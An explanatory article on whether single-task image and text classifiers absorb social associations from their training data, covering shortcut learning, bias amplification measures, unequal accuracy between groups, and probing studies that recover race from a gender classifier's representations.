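# Do single-task classifiers learn wider social associations from their training data?

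## What is a single-task classifier, and what would it mean for one to absorb a social association?

A single-task classifier is a machine-learning model trained on labeled examples to predict one kind of label, such as whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia or whether an online comment is toxic. Its only output is that label or a score for it. But the X-rays come from patients of different races, sexes and ages, the comments mention religions and political parties, and these properties are rarely spread evenly across the labels. Researchers who study fairness and privacy in machine learning therefore want to know whether such a model also absorbs social patterns that nobody set out to teach it. The answer depends a good deal on what "absorbs" means, which is easiest to explain with a small example.

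### The parts of a classifier

A hypothetical network that sorts photographs into "cooking" and "not cooking" would be a single-task classifier. The example is based on Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017). *Men Also Like Shopping* studied imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with the activity shown and the people and things involved. In the training portion of imSitu, a man does the cooking in 33% of the cooking pictures and a woman in the rest. The paper's model was trained to name both the activity and who was carrying it out, including their gender. The cooking classifier would be trained on the photographs and cooking labels, without any gender labels.

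The input, x, is the photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), so a picture of 50 by 50 pixels becomes 7,500 numbers. The label, y, is 1 for cooking and 0 for anything else. The classifier is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, the weights, start out random. It takes x and outputs a score, p, between 0 and 1, which serves as the estimated probability of cooking.

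Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the score is from the label. The usual loss for a yes-or-no label is cross-entropy, which for a score p is −log p if the picture shows cooking and −log(1 − p) if it does not. For a cooking picture, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, a score of 0.5 about 0.7, and a score of 0.1 about 2.3, so confident mistakes produce large losses. After each batch of pictures, the training program works out how every weight contributed to the loss and shifts each one slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. In the plain version of this procedure, only the loss guides these changes. It has no term that encourages or discourages the use of gender, so if the cook's apparent gender helps to guess the label, relying on it lowers the loss as any other cue would.

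*Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) describes a model as an encoder E followed by a classifier C. The encoder turns the input into a representation, z = E(x), which is a shorter list of numbers that stands for the input. C turns the representation into a probability for each label, p(y|z). One of the paper's networks takes face pictures of 50 by 50 pixels, passes them through three layers that pick up local patterns and then two further layers, and produces a representation of 64 numbers for each picture, which is all that C receives.

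In the simplest case, that part is a single final layer. It multiplies each number in z by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1: p = σ(w·z + b), where w is the list of weights, b is the constant and σ is the squeezing function. The score therefore depends on z along only one direction, the direction of w. Two photographs can have very different representations and still get the same score if w·z is the same for both. Most of the information z contains about a photograph may never show in the output.

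### Predicting the label and predicting the input

The cooking classifier is trained to estimate p(y|x), the probability of the label given the photograph. This is one factor of the joint distribution of photographs and labels, p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x). The other factor, p(x), describes which photographs occur, and therefore what tends to appear together in them, such as aprons with stoves, hospital beds with nurses, and certain people with certain jobs. The classifier's loss does not measure how well it models p(x).

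General-purpose models mostly start from the other factor. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train on broad data, generally by self-supervision at scale, and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Its examples were the language models BERT and GPT-3 and the image-and-text model CLIP. In self-supervision, the training target comes from the data themselves. Such models learn from raw, unlabelled data "by predicting missing information or inherent structures", which removes the need for large numbers of hand-made labels (*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, a 2025 survey).

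A GPT-style language model predicts each word from the words before it, and multiplying these predictions together gives an estimate of p(x), the probability of the whole text. Suppose the training text contains many sentences like "the nurse told the patient that she would be back". The model lowers its loss by giving "she" a higher probability than "he" after "the nurse", roughly in proportion to how often each occurs. Training therefore directly rewards the model for learning which occupations and genders occur together. Much the same holds for an image model that has to fill in hidden patches of photographs. If the hidden patch is the face above an apron, the model can lower its loss by learning what such faces have in common in the training pictures.

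Learning a pattern, such as that most nurses in the photographs are women, lowers the cooking classifier's loss only if it helps tell cooking from other activities. This is the main reason to expect fewer social associations in a narrow model than in a general-purpose one. It is a reasonable argument but not a conclusive one, because the loss doesn't penalise extra information either. If an encoder needs a fairly rich description of people and rooms to recognise cooking, that description may include a good deal that isn't needed to predict the label, though how much has to be tested by experiment.

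### The distinction in law

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI as a model or system built for "only one specific task or a few very similar tasks", such as classifying animal species or playing chess, and contrasts it with general-purpose AI. Article 3(63) of the European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" regardless of how it is placed on the market, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The definition includes models trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, but does not require such training. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

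The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition. The amending regulation, on the EU's law database EUR-Lex, changes only one entry in the list of definitions, on safety components, and adds two on company size. Point 63 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, has the same wording that the Commission quoted a year earlier.

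That quotation appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which turn the definition into a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A classifier that can only return a cooking score does not meet the second condition, however large it is. Even a model that meets both conditions can fall outside the definition if its abilities are too narrow. For example, a model whose training took 10^24 operations does not qualify if transcribing speech is all it does competently. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they make clear that the definition depends on what the finished model can do, not on where its weights came from. For the question of social associations, the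 origin of the weights matters at least as much as the model's abilities.

### Two senses of "trained only on one task"

Developers build many commercial single-task classifiers by taking a general-purpose model, giving it a new final layer, and continuing its training on labelled examples of the task. The first, broad stage of training is called pretraining and the second is called fine-tuning. *Recital 97* of the AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, notes that general-purpose models "may be further modified or fine-tuned into new models". Fine-tuning usually doesn't bring the legal duties of a general-purpose provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, those duties arise only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. A small firm that turns a large language model into a comment filter will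 stay far below that threshold. Its product can be narrow by any legal or commercial standard even though broad data shaped almost all of its weights.

"Trained only on one task" has a strict sense and a loose one. In the strict sense, the model starts with random weights, and every update comes from the loss on one kind of label. In the loose sense, only the last stage of training has to use that label. Suppose someone finds that a cooking classifier associates women with kitchens. If the classifier is single-task in the strict sense, the association came from the cooking photographs and their labels, which were its only training data. If it is single-task only in the loose sense, the association may have come from pretraining, so the finding is weak evidence about what a model can learn from one kind of label.

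Published work does not always separate the two senses. Song and Shmatikov used small networks for their face pictures, but for photographs of places they started with layers pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Zhao and colleagues also built on pretrained image networks. ImageNet pretraining falls between the two senses because it covers a broad range of things but trains the network to predict labels, not the photographs themselves. Results from such models are therefore weaker evidence about the strict case.

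### Three claims about what the classifier has absorbed

A social association is a learned link between a social group and something else, such as an activity, a judgment or a diagnosis. It is distinct from the pattern in the data, which Zhao and colleagues measure by dividing the number of cooking pictures with a man by the number with a man or a woman. For cooking this gives 0.33, where 0.5 would be parity. Parity is a rough baseline, because if women made up two thirds of the people in every category, a two-thirds share among the cooks would not be specific to cooking. This is of little concern in imSitu, where 64.6% of the activities lean towards men. These figures describe the photographs. A model trained on them may or may not contain a matching link, and people who say that it does may mean any of three things.

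Absorbing an association may mean that the model encodes the trait s, here the apparent gender of the person in the picture. The model's representation z encodes s if someone can predict s from z better than chance. The usual test is to train a probe, a small second model, to predict s from z while the classifier's own weights stay frozen. Chance means the accuracy of the best blind guess, which can be high. For example, always answering "woman" is right for about 67% of imSitu's cooking pictures. Beating chance still shows little, because the representation is computed from a photograph in which the person's gender was visible, and even a network with random weights preserves some of that information.

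Song and Shmatikov use a stricter notion, which they call overlearning. It covers only traits that lie outside the training objective, are not finer or coarser versions of the label, and do not correlate with the label in the data. Gender in the cooking pictures would not qualify, because it correlates with the label. The distinction matters because the reason a model learns a cue that helps it predict the label may not explain why it learns one that doesn't.

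A stronger claim is that the classifier uses the trait, meaning that changing or removing the trait's trace in the photograph or the representation changes the score. The formula for the final layer shows why a classifier can encode a trait without using it. Suppose that gender corresponds to some direction u in the representation. Moving z a distance t along u changes the sum w·z by t(w·u). If w·u is zero, this movement leaves the score unchanged, even though a probe may be able to read gender from the representation perfectly. If w·u is large, a man at a stove may get a lower cooking score than a woman at the same stove. The classifier's own decisions can treat people unequally based on the trait only if it uses the trait. Encoding without use can still do harm, because anyone who obtains the representations can extract the trait from them.

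The strongest claim is that the model holds many associations unrelated to its task, as a general-purpose model might. A cooking classifier would then also link women with nursing, men with engineering, or a skin colour with crime. To do this, the network would have to represent nursing and engineering as well as gender, and connect them, though its loss gave it no direct reason to do so. Neither of the weaker claims implies this one, because a classifier could rely heavily on gender to recognise cooking and contain no other social association.

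This last claim is also the hardest to check, because the model performs only one task. A researcher can give a language model unfinished sentences about a nurse, an engineer and a burglar, and infer the model's associations from the completions. The cooking classifier takes a photograph and returns only a cooking score. If the score rises for a picture of a woman in a hospital ward, the cause may be a link between women and cooking, or the steel surfaces and white coats that wards share with restaurant kitchens. Cooking scores cannot show directly whether the model associates women with nursing, so their failure to show it is not evidence that the association is absent.

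The researcher can also examine the representation directly, for instance by measuring whether pictures of women lie closer to pictures of hospitals than pictures of men do. But closeness may reflect only shared colours and backgrounds, and if it never affects a cooking score, people can reasonably disagree about whether the classifier "holds" the association or the researcher has only found a regularity in its numbers. Attaching a new final layer and training it to recognise nurses would give the model a second task, but the new training examples have their own social patterns, which are hard to separate from what the encoder already contained.

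## How can training on one label teach a model about social groups?

Training rewards a classifier for using gender only if gender helps predict the label even when the other cues in the photograph are known. In a simple enough example, we can use elementary probability to calculate the size of that reward and its effect on the classifier's decisions.

### When gender helps to predict the label

Suppose that half of the training photographs show cooking. Women appear in two thirds of the cooking pictures, as in imSitu, and in one third of the others. Men appear in the rest. Kitchen utensils are visible in 60% of the cooking pictures and 40% of the others. The classifier can use only two cues, the person's gender and whether utensils are visible. Within each class these cues are independent, so women and men are equally likely to appear with utensils.

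A woman with utensils then appears in 40% of the cooking pictures (2/3 × 0.6) and 13.3% of the others (1/3 × 0.4). The classes are the same size, so by Bayes' rule the probability that such a picture shows cooking is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.133), or 0.75. The table gives the probability for every combination under these assumptions and under two variations.

| The picture shows | Weak utensil cue (60% and 40%) | Strong utensil cue (90% and 10%) | Weak utensil cue, gender unrelated to cooking |
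|---|---|---|---|
| a woman, utensils | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| a woman, no utensils | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| a man, utensils | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| a man, no utensils | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Average cross-entropy is lowest when every score equals the true probability given the cues, so training pushes the scores towards the values in the first column. A classifier that used only the utensils could reach an average loss as low as 0.673, while one that also used gender could reach 0.619.

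If the developer now counts every score above 0.5 as "cooking", the classifier labels every woman as cooking and no man, whether or not the picture shows utensils. Women made up 67% of the people in the cooking pictures, but they make up 100% of the people in the pictures labelled as cooking. The cut-off causes this exaggeration. The scores themselves average 0.67 over all pictures of women, which matches the share of those pictures that show cooking. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still prefer labelling by gender to labelling by utensils alone, because it is right for 67% of the pictures rather than 60%.

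When the utensil cue is strong, the classifier's yes-or-no decisions depend only on whether utensils are present. Gender still affects the scores, which are 0.82 for men with utensils and 0.95 for women with utensils. An image search that ranked these pictures by score would therefore put the women first, even though the yes-or-no answers are the same. Using gender lowers the average loss from 0.325 to 0.304, less than half the earlier reduction.

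In the last column, women are equally common in both classes. Gender therefore doesn't help the classifier predict the label, so the scores depend only on the utensils and the reward is zero.

### Links that earn nothing

A cue s can reduce the average loss by at most the conditional mutual information I(y; s | c), where y is the label and c stands for the other cues the model uses. This quantity is zero exactly when s does not change the probability of the label once c is known.

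That is a different condition from s and y being uncorrelated. If utensils appeared in every cooking picture and in no other, gender would add no information about the label, even though two thirds of the cooks were women. Gender can also add information when it is uncorrelated with the label. Suppose that the two classes are the same size and each has equal numbers of women and men. Among pictures of men, utensils appear in 90% of those that show cooking and 10% of those that don't. Among pictures of women, the figures are 60% and 40%. A picture with utensils then shows cooking with probability 0.9 if the person is a man and 0.6 if the person is a woman, so a classifier can lower its loss by treating men and women differently. Balancing the numbers of men and women in each class therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier has no reason to use gender.

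The same condition determines whether learning a link between two things in the pictures helps the classifier. Suppose that flowers appear in 30% of the pictures of women and 10% of the pictures of men, whatever the activity. The cooking classifier gains nothing from this link when the person is clearly visible, because flowers don't change the probability of cooking once gender is known. If the person is mostly out of the frame and no other cue helps, flowers are weak evidence that the person is a woman, and therefore raise the probability of cooking from 0.50 to 0.58.

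### Shortcuts

Networks learn from a limited number of examples through many small adjustments, not by applying Bayes' rule, and some cues are easier to extract from pixels than others. For the cooking classifier, gender is what researchers call a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about.

A network's reliance on a shortcut depends on both how reliably the shortcut indicates the label and how easily the model can extract it from the input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these properties predictivity and availability. They generated artificial data with a "core" cue that indicated the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was less reliable but more available, for example because its signal was larger. Since the two cues were correlated, even an ideal classifier would rely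 on the shortcut to some degree. They therefore measured each network's reliance on the shortcut and subtracted that of the statistically optimal classifier. The difference can range from −1 to 1, and in one example it was 0.53.

When the less reliable cue was available enough, the networks relied on it more than on the better one. Linear models showed little of this bias, but networks with a single nonlinear hidden layer had it, and deeper networks had more. The bias also appeared in ResNet-18, a standard image network, when it was trained on simple images in which the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the label. The network relied more on the circle if it covered more pixels, even when the square was the better guide. In an earlier experiment in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), a model relied more on an easy cue that was right 80% of the time than on a difficult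 one that was right 90% of the time.

These experiments used abstract cues rather than pictures of people. In a photograph, a person often fills a large part of the image, while a whisk or a pan may cover only a few pixels. If availability has the same effect in photographs, a cooking classifier could rely on gender more than the numbers in the worked example would justify.

### Bias amplification

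*Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, a 2024 survey by Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, uses the cooking classifier as an example and says it can be expected to predict cooking at different rates for women and men unless developers intervene. But a difference in rates alone shows little. In the worked example, twice as many women as men are cooking, so a perfect classifier would label twice as many women as men as cooking. Measures of bias amplification are meant to isolate what the model adds. A model amplifies bias if the link between group and label is stronger in its predictions than in its training data.

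Zhao and colleagues introduced the first such measure in 2017. For an activity o and a gender g, let b*(o, g) be the share of g among the people in the training pictures of o, and let b̃(o, g) be the same share in the model's predictions on new pictures. The measure adds up the differences b̃ − b* for every pair in which b* is above one half, then divides by the number of activities. In imSitu's cooking pictures, the share of men fell from 33% in the training data to 16% in the predictions. For "tuning", it rose from 88% to 100%. The average amplification was 0.050 over all activities and 0.072 over those in which one gender had a share of at least 70%.

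These figures, often cited as evidence that classifiers exaggerate stereotypes, are weaker evidence about single-task classifiers than they seem. The 2017 model also predicted gender, so it could mistake a man in an apron for a woman. That mistake raised the share of women among its predicted cooks without changing which pictures it labelled as cooking. A classifier that never predicts gender cannot make this mistake.

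Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, separated the two kinds of error. They write A for the sensitive trait and T for the task. Amplification in the direction A→T means that the person's group distorts the prediction of the task, and T→A means that the task distorts the prediction of the group. For a single-task classifier only A→T exists. For each group a and label t, it starts from the difference

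Δ(a, t) = P(predicted label is t | group a) − P(true label is t | group a).

The difference counts as positive amplification if it strengthens the existing link and as negative if it weakens it:

BiasAmp(A→T) = average over all a and t of r(a, t) · Δ(a, t),

where r is +1 if t is more common in group a than in the data as a whole, and −1 otherwise. In the worked example with the weak utensil cue, the share of women labelled as cooking rises from 67% to 100% and the share of men falls from 33% to 0%, so the amplification is 0.33.

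The separation changed the interpretation of earlier results. Zhao and colleagues had also tested a model on COCO, a collection of photographs labelled with the objects in them, and found that keyboards became more strongly associated with men. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model predicted a man in 78% of the pictures with a keyboard, when the true figure was 70%, but predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men. The error was in predicting gender. They also found that the model predicted "man" for 75.6% of the pictures, when the true figure was 71.2%. Adjusting the cut-off so that the two figures matched reduced the measured amplification from 0.040 to 0.001.

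When they trained their own network on COCO, amplification from task to gender was 0.027. Amplification from gender to task, the only kind a single-task classifier can show, was 0.0009 with a margin of error of 0.0017, which is indistinguishable from zero. This figure is an average over 66 objects, so positive and negative values can cancel out, and the network was pretrained on ImageNet and also predicted gender. Still, the result is a good reason not to apply the 2017 cooking figures to single-task classifiers.

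### What the measure leaves out

A classifier can use gender and still show no amplification. With the strong utensil cue in the worked example, gender changes every score, but the measure is −0.03. The classifier labels 63% of the women as cooking when 67% of them are, so by this measure it slightly weakens the link between women and cooking. The measure compares final decisions with the data, so a model that makes no errors scores zero whatever cues it relies on.

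The measure also treats the labels as the truth. When Wang and Russakovsky applied it to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, amplification was close to zero at almost every cut-off. But at all realistic cut-offs, the rate at which the tool wrongly classed people as high-risk differed greatly between two racial groups. If the labels reflect human judgments or unequal policing, a model can reproduce them and still get a perfect score.

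*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) adapts the measure to the automated scoring of students' work, using the A→T direction to compare English language learners with other students. Within any group, the share predicted to score high minus the share that truly does equals false positives minus false negatives, each as a share of the group. Amplification can therefore come from undeserved high scores for the other students, from missed high scores among the learners, or from both. The two errors harm different people and may need different remedies.

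Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) point out in *DPA* that several of the measures that count how often group and label occur together cannot detect amplification if the two are balanced in the training data. Their example is a version of imSitu in which half the cooks are women, but the women wear hairnets and the men mostly don't. A model could learn a link between hairnets, women and cooking that isn't in the labels. They instead train a small second model to predict the label from the group, once with the true labels and once with the classifier's decisions. Their measure is (Ψ(M) − Ψ(D)) / (Ψ(M) + Ψ(D)), where Ψ(D) is the second model's success rate with the true labels and Ψ(M) is its success rate with the classifier's decisions. To keep ordinary mistakes from counting as bias, they first flip true labels at random until the labels are as inaccurate as the classifier's decisions.

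### When amplification occurs

The cleanest evidence on single-task classifiers comes from *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022). The researchers took standard collections of small pictures, such as CIFAR-100, and randomly divided the object categories into a positive and a negative class. They then created two groups by inverting some of the pictures, somewhat like photographic negatives. They inverted a share 1/2 − ε of the positive pictures and 1/2 + ε of the negative ones, so ε set the strength of the link between group and class. They trained networks to predict only the class. Since inversion has nothing to do with the objects, any effect it had on the predictions came from the link the researchers had built into the data.

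With no link in the data (ε = 0), Hall and colleagues found no amplification. When group and class matched perfectly there was none either, because a perfect link cannot become stronger. At the levels in between, the networks consistently amplified the link. The strength of the effect varied with several choices that developers make for other reasons:

- **Size of the network.** Amplification was lowest at a medium capacity. Hall and colleagues suggest that small networks rely on inversion because it is easy to detect, while very large ones can detect both the object and the inversion and use the second to become more confident.
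- **Amount of data.** Beyond a certain point, more training pictures reduced amplification. It was also low with very few pictures, possibly because the networks then memorised accidents of the sample and missed the link altogether.
- **Overconfidence.** Networks whose confidence exceeded their accuracy tended to amplify more, but the relation was weak, and among small networks it ran the other way.
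- **Training time.** Amplification was strongest early in training, fell as accuracy improved, and rose slightly at the end.

The networks' accuracy on each combination of group and class explains the early peak. They soon did well on pictures whose class was the usual one for their group, but at first did very badly on the exceptions, because they had learned to detect inversion before they learned to detect the objects. Hall and colleagues tested this by swapping the roles, making inversion the class to predict and object type the group. Early in training, the networks then weakened the link between inversion and object type.

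In another experiment, they blended two pictures, one that determined the class and one that determined the group, and varied which was more visible. The networks weakened the link between class and group when the group was hard to see. Amplification became positive only when the group picture was more visible than the class picture, and it grew as that difference increased. The researchers conclude that amplification occurs mainly when the group is easier to recognise than the class. On this account, a classifier that detects a subtle sign of disease in photographs of faces would be more likely to amplify such a link than one that detects bicycles.

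The artificial groups let the researchers control the link exactly, which is the study's strength. But they are also its main limit, because inverting a picture changes every pixel in the same way, whereas gender or ethnicity shows in many partial and overlapping signs. The study covered only two groups, two classes and image recognition.

Relying on many partial signs may also lead a classifier to predict one class more often than it occurs. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, studied this excess, which is different from a link with a social group, and found two causes. One is the cut-off effect from the worked example. If the cues are weak and one class is more common, the most accurate classifier will predict the common class too often. In a data set on drug use, 78% of the people belonged to the larger class, and a simple statistical classifier predicted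 that class about 12 percentage points too often. Correcting this kind of excess lowers accuracy.

The other cause is that, when data are scarce, gradient descent (the usual training method, which adjusts a network's weights step by step) makes the network rely too much on cues that are only slightly informative. If many of these cues point to the same class, the small errors add up. Leino and colleagues found that this happened even when both classes were equally common, and that it faded as the amount of data grew. They could often remove it without losing accuracy. In a network trained to predict whether annotators had called a face "attractive", taking out the features responsible removed 95% of the excess. They did not study social groups, but the same mechanism could apply there. Hair, clothes, posture and surroundings may each be slightly informative about gender, and if they all point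 towards cooking, a network trained on too few pictures could overrate each of them.

### Unequal accuracy without any link in the data

A classifier can also treat groups differently without having learned any association. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, gave two groups the same number of examples and the same mix of labels, so that group membership did not predict the label. They measured the difference in accuracy between the groups, first with a separate network trained on each group and then with one network trained on both. With ResNet-18, the difference was about 1.19 times as large in the joint network as with separate networks. The joint network did better on the group that was easier for it to classify, at the expense of the other. With LeNet, a much simpler network, the difference was 0.84 times as large in the joint network,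 though LeNet was also less accurate overall.

The same thing happened with faces when Bell and Sagun trained a ResNet-18 from random weights to estimate age on FairFace, a collection of photographs that annotators had labelled by perceived race. They balanced the groups in size and age. The network was least accurate for people labelled as black, and in all but one comparison with another group, the gap was larger than expected from training on each group separately. Joint training reduced the gaps for people labelled as white. The network is strictly a single-task classifier, and its error rates differ between racial groups. But this does not show that it linked race with age, since a network can be less accurate on some groups' faces without associating them with any particular age.

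Hall and colleagues found no amplification without a link in the data, while Bell and Sagun did, but the results are compatible because the first study measured the strength of a link and the second measured a gap in accuracy. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) derived the widening of this gap mathematically for a simplified linear model. They showed that a single model trained on two equally large groups can have a wider gap in error than two separate models, even without a misleading correlation. This tends to happen when the model has more adjustable numbers than training examples, and especially when the number of input features is close to the number of examples. Training on both groups together can also narrow the gap. In an experiment with coloured digits, the researchers made 25% of the labels wrong for one colour and 5% for the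 other, and the group with the noisier labels benefited from the cleaner ones. The theory predicts almost no amplification after a short training time, whereas Bell and Sagun's networks amplified most near the start, so the theory's details may not carry over to ordinary image networks.

Training time matters in another way when one group is small. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) split the loss into a majority part and a minority part. If the minority is small, its part barely affects the direction of each adjustment. Almost everywhere, a step that lowers the total loss also lowers the majority's loss, so training may first produce what they call a stereotypical predictor, which fits the majority and ignores the minority. The best overall solution is close to this predictor, but reaching it can take a long time because the remaining adjustments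 are tiny.

The researchers measured the delay on Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether a person has a high income. Women with high incomes made up 3% of the training data. The network needed 416% more training to reach 90% accuracy for these women than to reach 90% overall. A developer who stopped training once overall accuracy looked good would get a model that misses many of them. It is unclear how much of the delay is due to gender, because high incomes are also uncommon among men in these data, and the study put men with high incomes in the majority group instead of reporting their delay separately. On CIFAR-10, larger networks had shorter delays, but still had them when a category was rare.

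## Do classifiers come to recognise traits unrelated to their label?

Training doesn't reward a classifier for recognising a trait that doesn't help to predict the label, and Hall and colleagues found no amplification when they built no link between group and class into their data. But researchers have predicted race from the representations of a network trained only to tell women from men, although race and gender were almost unrelated in its training data. Whether this means that the network learned to recognise race depends on what this test measures.

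### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a gender classifier encodes race. She freezes the trained classifier, passes race-labelled face pictures through its encoder, and records the representation z of each. She trains a probe to predict race from some of these representations, tests it on the rest, and compares its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common race.

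The simplest probe for a trait with two values has the same form as the classifier's final layer, σ(v·z + c), but with its own weights v and constant c. It works well if a flat boundary separates the two groups in the representation. Probes with hidden layers can also find curved boundaries, so they are often more accurate, but their results are harder to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, warns that a complex probe may itself compute the trait from loosely related signals, or exploit noise. It recommends simple probes where possible. A low score isn't conclusive either, because the probe may be too weak to detect the trait.

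Several controls help with these problems. In a control task, the researcher gives the inputs random labels and trains the same kind of probe to predict them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real trait minus its accuracy on the random labels. If selectivity is low, the probe's own flexibility may explain its success. The researcher can also train a probe on the raw input, or on an untrained baseline, which is a network with the same layers but random weights. The untrained baseline is needed to test the effect of training, because the control task tests only the probe. High selectivity alone therefore doesn't show that the classifier learned anything about the trait in training.

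### Race in a gender classifier

Song and Shmatikov probed classifiers for seven datasets. Their probes had two hidden layers and took as input the last representation before the output, where one would expect a network to be most specialised for its task. The table compares the probes' accuracy with that of always guessing the most common answer. It also gives the paper's figures for Cramér's V, which measures the correlation between label and trait from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

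| Data | Label | Trait | Cramér's V | Blind guess | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, face pictures | gender | race | 0.035 | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| FaceScrub, face pictures | gender | identity | 0.044 | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Places365, photographs of places | indoors or outdoors | type of scene | 0.052 | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| Yelp, reviews | review score | author | 0.033 | 15.9% | 33.1% |
| Twitter, tweets | author's age | author | 0.134 | 6.9% | 38.5% |
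| Health, medical records | whether an index of mortality risk is above zero | age group | 0.149 | 16.0% | 32.5% |
| PIPA, heads cropped from photo albums | identity | whether two heads come from the same photo | not given | 68.5% | 88.0% |

The networks for PIPA and Places365 started with layers pretrained on ImageNet, so these two rows are weaker evidence about what a network learns from a single label.

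Some of the correlations in the table understate how closely the trait is related to the label. Each person in FaceScrub has one gender, so identity completely determines the label, and the usual formula for Cramér's V would give 1, not 0.044. Similarly, the author determines the age label in the Twitter data, and the type of scene largely determines whether a place is indoors. These relationships don't account for the results. A probe given only a person's gender could do no better than predict the most common woman or man in FaceScrub, and would be right at most 2.8% of the time. But UTKFace is a cleaner example of a trait unrelated to the label.

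UTKFace contains over 23,000 faces. The classifier got the gender right for 90.4% of the test pictures, and the probe got the race right for 62.2%. Gender is almost no help in predicting race in these data, so the link between the two can't explain why the probe beat guessing by nearly 20 percentage points.

Song and Shmatikov then trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race and tested the probes on pictures of people of four races. The probes were right 61.95% of the time when the classifier had seen only white faces, 61.99% with only black faces, 60.85% with only Asian faces and 60.81% with only Indian faces. They present this as a sign of how far the problem extends, since nobody can remove a trait from the training data if it was never there. A network that sees faces of only one race also has no examples from which to learn how races differ, let alone what goes with each race.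 Since the probes still did almost as well as before, what they detected did not depend on any social pattern involving race in the classifier's training pictures.

The researchers attribute this to low-level features that different tasks share. To check this, they trained one network to predict gender and another to predict the sensitive trait, then compared their representations layer by layer with a standard measure of similarity. The lower layers of the two networks became very similar early in training, and on FaceScrub even the higher layers were similar. Both networks presumably need to detect edges, shading and the shapes of facial features, which also contain clues to race and identity.

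The researchers also suspect that complex training data lead a network to build more general features. They trained one gender classifier on faces of 50 people and another on faces of 500, using the same number of pictures for each. Partway through training, the network trained on 500 people had representations that differed more from those of a randomly initialised network. This fits the idea that more varied faces require a richer description, but the difference doesn't show that the added features were about race or identity.

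An experiment that reused the networks gives more direct evidence that gender training helped. Song and Shmatikov kept the lower layers of each picture classifier, attached new upper layers, and trained the result to predict the sensitive trait from a set of examples 2% to 10% the size of the original data. They compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same examples. For race, the reused network was ahead by 4.7 percentage points with the smallest set and by 0.3 to 2.8 points with larger ones. For identity, it was ahead by 7 to 15 points. For age in the medical records, it had no consistent advantage and did slightly worse in three of five comparisons.

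So training on gender did produce something useful for recognising race, though not much. But a network trained from scratch on a few hundred faces is easy to beat, because it has to learn how to process faces from those few examples. Comparing against it is also different from running the same probe on a frozen random network. The paper's main results compare the probes only with guessing, so they don't show how much of the 62.2% was due to training.

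### What an untrained network preserves

A network with random weights scrambles its input but does not necessarily erase the information in it. A single layer, for example, might compute z = Wx, where W is a table of random weights that turns the pixels x into k numbers. If the average pictures of two groups differ by δ, their average representations differ by Wδ. If the weights are independent, with mean zero and variance 1/k, the expected squared length of Wδ equals the squared length of δ. The difference between the groups therefore survives, and a probe can find it if it is large enough compared with the variation within each group. Real networks have further layers and nonlinear steps that lose some information, but they are not guaranteed to lose any particular trait.

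In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen measured how much information about a picture's features survives in the upper layers of two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. They generated pictures in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, and trained simple linear probes to identify each feature from those layers. Before the networks had any training, the probes identified all three features well above chance in both. Colour was the easiest, followed by shape and then texture. The probe identified colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer (convolutional layers detect local patterns).

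They also used pictures of a large letter made up of copies of a small one. In that same layer of an untrained AlexNet, probes identified each letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. For an untrained ResNet-50, the figure was about 25%. A researcher who compared these results only with chance might wrongly conclude that the networks had learned to recognise letters.

Next they trained networks to classify one feature while the others varied independently of it. A probe could then decode the labelled feature more accurately than from the untrained network, unless its accuracy was already perfect. It decoded the other features less accurately, though still above chance, so training had partly suppressed them. If researchers had probed only the trained networks, they would have found colour in a shape classifier and might have wrongly concluded that it had learned colour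 during training.

Training could make a feature harder to decode from a network even when that feature predicted the label. When both shape and colour predicted the label perfectly, AlexNet came to represent colour almost perfectly, but shape became harder to decode from some layers than before training. Training favoured whichever feature was easier to decode from the untrained network. Networks trained to classify different features had representations more similar to an untrained network's than to each other's.

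In *Reducing Overlearning through Disentangled Representations by Suppressing Unknown Tasks*, Panwar, Tater and colleagues (2020) trained an Inception-v1 network from scratch on the single task of recognising five shapes. The 63,000 training pictures contained every combination of shape, size, colour, location and background equally often, so the other features gave no clue to the shape. Probes could nevertheless identify the shape's location with 99.98% accuracy (chance is 25%), its size with 97% (chance is 33%), its colour with 51% (chance is 14%) and the type of background with 92% (chance is 33%).

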